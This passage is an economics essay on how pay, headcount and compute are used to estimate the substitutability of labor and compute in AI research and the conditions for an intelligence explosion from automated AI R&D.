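The baseline regression gives σ = 2.58, so compute and labor appear to be strong substitutes. Whitfill and Wu also tried a version in which researchers need experiments close to the size of the company's largest models, and each such experiment takes more compute as the models grow. This version gives σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that experiments and labor are perfect complements.

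Over the decade, these companies' spending shifted from staff toward compute, and the two versions lead to different explanations of that shift. In the baseline version, companies seem to have replaced expensive labor with compute, because a unit of compute became much cheaper relative to pay. The other version uses the price of experiments near the frontier, which rose. If the price of compute falls to a tenth and the largest models need 1,000 times as much, an experiment of that size costs 100 times as much. Companies that spend a growing share of their money on something whose price is rising probably cannot do without it.

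The two answers imply different conditions for an "intelligence explosion", in which algorithms improve at an ever faster rate. In the study's model, the rate of improvement is proportional to A^φ × F^λ, where A is the quality of current algorithms, φ measures whether past progress makes further progress easier, and λ measures how much researchers get in each other's way. If σ is above 1, an explosion without extra compute requires φ + λ > 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible. If σ is below 1, it requires φ > 1, but then a constant number of human researchers could produce an explosion without any help from AI, which they find implausible.

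The −0.10 estimate is weaker evidence than it looks. Research compute is always a third of training compute in these data, and the second regression holds training compute constant, so research compute cannot vary on its own. The estimate therefore reflects only how headcount moved with relative pay. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the fixed ratio could make this result badly wrong.

They also repeated both regressions with different data or methods:

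| Version | σ, baseline | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main results | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onward only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Relative pay predicted from local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The DeepMind row is the best check on the pay data, because company accounts supplied pay for ten of its 11 years. Its baseline estimate is close to the main one, so the improvised pay figures for other companies probably don't explain the result. Compute prices matter more, since calculating them differently moved the baseline estimate to just below 1, though Whitfill and Wu describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar.

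The last row addresses a problem that unmeasured quality could cause. Researchers who become more productive may both earn more and make better use of compute, which would link pay to compute per person even if companies never substituted between labor and compute. To isolate changes in pay that have other causes, Whitfill and Wu used local wages for skilled workers, which should not depend on how good one company's researchers are. The result barely changed, but the regression still does not adjust labor for quality.

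In 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called the earlier findings "inconclusive". They proposed giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute, which would avoid the need to infer σ from pay.

### How errors in pay change the estimate

A hypothetical company, observed at the start and end of a decade, shows how much the pay data matter. Its pay relative to the price of compute rises 40-fold (3.69 in natural logs), and its compute per employee rises about 13,600-fold (9.52 in logs). With only two observations, the slope is the ratio of these log changes, 9.52 ÷ 3.69 = 2.58, the same as the baseline estimate.

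If the pay figures track salary, but total compensation grew by a factor 2.5 times as large, the figures understate the rise in log relative pay by 0.92, the logarithm of 2.5. The true rise is 4.61, and the slope falls to 2.07. Companies responded to a larger change in price than the analyst thought, so they were less willing to substitute than the first estimate implied.

An increase in employee quality has the opposite effect. If the average employee became twice as productive, the company had twice as much effective labor as a headcount would show, and each unit of that labor cost half as much. Both logarithms fall by 0.69, and the slope rises to 2.95.

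| What really happened | Rise in ln(pay ÷ compute price) | Rise in ln(compute ÷ labor) | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data are correct | 3.69 | 9.52 | 2.58 |
| Total pay grew 2.5 times as much as salary, with no change in quality | 4.61 | 9.52 | 2.07 |
| Quality per head doubled, and the pay data are correct | 3.00 | 8.83 | 2.95 |
| Total pay grew 2.5 times as much as salary, and quality rose in proportion | 3.69 | 8.60 | 2.33 |

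The second and fourth rows have the same payroll and headcount. They differ only in whether the extra pay bought better researchers or made the same researchers more expensive, which can't be determined from payroll data.

None of these corrections brings σ near 1, the boundary between substitutes and complements. Compute became cheaper relative to labor in this example, so σ is above 1 if compute spending grew faster than payroll. A quality adjustment changes how payroll is divided between the amount of labor and its price, but not payroll itself, so it cannot move σ across 1. An error in total pay could, but only if true pay grew 340 times as much as measured pay, because compute spending grew 340 times as much as measured payroll.

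Correcting the pay data would therefore refine the baseline estimate but not settle the study's question. The answer depends much more on whether researchers need ever-larger experiments and on how much compute companies used for research.

### Dividing spending by a wage, or counting people

Other studies use pay to measure the amount of labor instead of its price. Bloom and colleagues, for example, measure research effort by dividing research spending by the income of college graduates. In their best-known result, the number of transistors on a computer chip grew by a steady 35 percent a year from 1971 to 2014, while research effort rose 18-fold. Each researcher's contribution to that growth rate therefore fell by a factor of 18.

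The method's "effective number of researchers" differs from a headcount because research spending also pays for equipment and materials, as an OECD publication points out. OpenAI, for example, has about 4,000 employees and spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025. Dividing that spending by a round $100,000 per graduate gives almost 192,000 effective researchers.

Dividing research spending by a wage gives growth rates that are more meaningful than the levels, but even for growth rates the method suits AI poorly. If a company doubles its spending on compute while the price of compute halves, it gets four times as much compute, but dividing the spending by a steady wage shows only a doubling. An analyst can avoid this by dividing only payroll by the wage and using a separate price for compute.

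Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, took the opposite approach and counted people. They measured labor as the number of people in US occupations relevant to AI research, and related several measures of progress, including papers and patents, to

Y = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8

where Y is output, A is productivity, K is computing capital and L is labor. They took the exponent on labor from the share of research organizations' output that goes to pay.

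They assume that quality per person is fixed, citing as support that real wages in these occupations have kept a constant premium over the general wage since 1970. So even this headcount relies on pay data. A steady premium could mean that quality was steady, but it could also mean that quality rose while its price fell. The premium is also an average over a broad group, so it is weak evidence about a few companies at the frontier. In the earnings records that Akcigit and colleagues studied, the pay needed to reach the top 1 percent of AI researchers in industry rose 1.5 times as much as the pay needed to reach the top 10 percent.

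Labor has a weight of 0.8 in this model, so an error in L matters more than it would at a weight of one third, which is roughly labor's share of model training costs in the estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If quality per person really rose by 1 percent a year, the increase would add 0.8 percentage points to annual growth in output. Papers and patents grow by roughly 7 percent a year, doubling about every ten years, so rising quality would explain about a ninth of that growth. In the model, that share would appear as growth in A instead.

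The two approaches can diverge quickly. Labor at OpenAI's UK subsidiary doubled from 2024 to 2025 when measured by headcount, but roughly quadrupled when measured by staff costs divided by general graduate pay, assuming that pay rose by 4 percent.

Such gaps are more serious over short periods. An error that doubles measured labor over the 43 years of the chip data adds 1.6 percent a year to its growth, while the same error over three years adds 26 percent a year. This matters for the leading AI companies, which have existed in their current form for only a few years.

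### When extra spending raises pay instead of research

If the supply of researchers responds slowly to pay, a rise in research spending overstates the rise in research. Suppose that raising pay by 1 percent attracts 0.5 percent more researchers. If total payroll doubles, pay rises by 59 percent and the number of researchers by only 26 percent.

In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) found that US scientists' pay rose significantly when the government spent more on research, most of which goes to salaries. The effect was strongest in fields related to defense, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how much research government spending buys may be 30 to 50 percent too high. Higher pay also made research more expensive for companies that received no government money.

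Later evidence is mixed. *Do R&D tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?* (Lokshin and Mohnen, 2013) studied a Dutch scheme that covered part of the cost of employing researchers. A 10 percent increase in the fraction covered raised their pay by about 2 percent. But *The Effects of Government Subsidies on Business R&D Employment* (Thomson and Jensen, 2013) found little sign of this effect in 25 countries. Research employment responded to subsidies slightly more strongly than research spending had in earlier studies. If most of the money had gone into higher pay, employment should have responded less.

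The supply of people who have trained frontier models is probably less flexible than the supply of researchers in general, because almost the only way to get that experience is to work at one of a few companies. A single company can still expand quickly by hiring from its rivals, but this doesn't increase the industry's total research labor, so Goolsbee's warning applies most strongly to estimates for AI research as a whole.

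Treating higher pay as more labor also biases estimates of the return to research, the ratio of growth in algorithmic efficiency to growth in research effort. Suppose headcount triples in a year and payroll grows sixfold because pay doubles for people of the same quality. In Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration, algorithmic efficiency and compute also triple. Measuring labor by headcount gives a return of 1. Measuring it by payroll gives 0.83 if labor has a weight of one third in research effort and compute has the rest, so research appears less productive than it is.

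Cunningham and colleagues use the return to calculate how much AI must help with research for progress to keep accelerating by itself. With a return of 1, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many AI tests, would have to raise research effort by about 15 percent. With a return of 0.83, the threshold is 19 percent. If effective labor had only doubled while headcount tripled, the threshold would be 13 percent. Their estimate of the actual effect since early 2025 is 9 percent, which is probably too high and still below all three thresholds. They expect the effect to grow, and how labor is measured could then determine when the effect appears to reach the threshold.

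*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites other estimates, with returns of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. In its analysis, a value above 1 means that progress would accelerate once AI systems did all the research, unless something else held it back. The lowest estimate is already close to that threshold. If it was calculated by dividing by the growth rate of research input, it would fall to 1 if that rate were really 20 percent higher than measured, for example if input grew 2.3-fold a year instead of doubling. A steady rise in researchers' quality that headcounts miss could account for part of such a gap.

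### How AI tools make the measure circular

Suppose an AI coding agent helps a researcher get twice as much done. Her marginal product rises, and her employer may have to pay her more to keep her. An analyst who treats higher pay as higher quality then credits her with the AI's contribution.

Suppose a company employs 100 researchers, AI tools double their output, and competition raises their pay by 50 percent. A study that divides payroll by an unchanged outside wage will count 150 effective researchers, although the company still has 100 people. If the study also counts the compute that runs the AI tools as a separate input, it counts part of the tools' contribution twice.

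A pay-weighted labor index avoids the simplest form of this error because it does not change when everyone's pay rises and nobody joins or leaves. But AI tools may raise some people's pay more than others'. If senior researchers used to earn twice as much as junior ones and now earn four times as much, the index gives each later senior hire more weight relative to a junior one.

The problem is especially serious for studies of whether AI can speed up its own development, because they try to separate AI's contribution to research from people's, and pay weighting counts part of AI's contribution as human. It can also cause the opposite error. If AI systems take over a task, companies may cut the pay of the people who used to do it, and a pay-based measure would show their quality falling even though they are as able as before.

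Whitfill and Wu assume that AI did no research before 2025. They call 2024 a borderline case, and leaving it out hardly changes their results. Nobody could assume this in an updated study. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI systems completed 26 percent of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 percent in March.

Cunningham and colleagues treat AI labor as a separate input. They multiply the compute that runs AI researchers by a quality factor that depends on how capable the models are. The values they cite imply that one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index is equivalent to 16 to 35 percent more AI researchers. They measure human labor by headcount, with no adjustment for quality.

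Tadepalli instead separates people from AI by holding the number of human researchers fixed. Better technology then increases the research each unit of compute supplies and reduces the share of tasks only humans can do. This approach doesn't need pay data, but it requires estimates of both effects.

Cunningham and colleagues' method requires data on what companies spend to run AI systems for research, and no public data on that spending exist. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI labor.

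### Putting bounds on the quality adjustment

When the true relation between pay and productivity is unknown, an analyst can at least test how much it matters. The following formula is an illustration devised for this purpose, not a published method:

quality = (relative pay)^p

If p is 0, the total is a headcount. If p is 1, a researcher who earns 20 times as much as another counts 20 times as much. Using a value in between means assuming that researchers differ less in productivity than in pay.

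The table applies the formula to the invented company with 100 engineers and ten stars who each earn 20 times as much.

| p | One star counts as | Labor growth if stars double to 20 | Labor growth if engineers double to 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 engineer | 9% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 4.5 engineers | 31% | 69% |
| 1 | 20 engineers | 67% | 33% |

Raising p increases measured growth when the company hires stars and reduces it when the company hires engineers. The choice of p makes no difference if both groups grow at the same rate.

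Even the wide range in the column for stars has a moderate effect on total research effort. If compute triples over the same year and labor has a weight of one third, research effort grows 2.1-fold when p is 0 and 2.5-fold when p is 1. If algorithmic efficiency also triples, the return to research is 1.44 when p is 0 and 1.22 when p is 1.

Evidence on individual researchers suggests which values of p are plausible. If a star is 1.5 times as productive as an engineer, as in Epoch AI's example of ten experiments, p is about 0.14 and doubling the stars raises labor by 13 percent. Values above 1 are possible where employers compress pay. In the laboratories Shockley described, the best researcher earned at most twice the average but produced ten times as much, which implies a p of at least 3.3. Values from 0 to 1 fit AI companies' largest pay packages better than they fit staff within an ordinary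 pay band.

Setting p below 1 also means rejecting the assumption in Cunningham and colleagues' formula that companies minimize the cost of research. If they do, each group's share of spending already measures how much its growth contributes, and p should be 1. A lower value implies that companies pay stars partly for something other than research, such as keeping them away from rivals.

### Practices that reduce the error

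Using pay weights from a fixed base year prevents a hiring boom from changing how much each researcher counts in the estimate. Suppose a lab has ten engineers for every star, and stars earned ten times as much as engineers in 2023 and 20 times as much in 2026. Doubling the number of stars raises estimated labor by 50 percent with the 2023 weights and by 67 percent with the 2026 weights. Choosing a base year before coding agents became common also keeps most of AI's contribution out of the weights. But fixed weights miss real changes in relative productivity, so an analyst should check whether a later base year gives a similar answer.

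Broad groups, such as all research scientists at one level, keep any single contract from determining a weight. They are most useful for tracking growth and least useful for finding out whether a company depends on a few people.

The definition of pay should stay the same across the series. A series that begins with total staff costs and continues with salaries for one type of researcher can show growth that never happened. If the source has to change, collecting both measures for at least one year would show how large a jump the switch causes. Repeating the analysis with only the best-documented company, as Whitfill and Wu did with DeepMind, takes little work and helps show whether the result depends on the weaker records.

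A measure of researcher quality that does not use pay would provide a more independent check. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) uses a neural network to estimate researchers' skill from their publication records. The network's estimates explain 60 to 80 percent of the variation in key publication outcomes, compared with less than 20 percent for standard linear models. The paper uses them to measure the labor behind 151 image-recognition systems from 2012 to 2021. This method would work less well at companies that now publish little of their research, and it predicts publication outcomes rather than research progress.

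Managers inside the companies could easily supply better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking them how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Asking them separately about doubling junior staff and doubling senior staff would give an estimate of the two groups' relative productivity that does not depend on pay.
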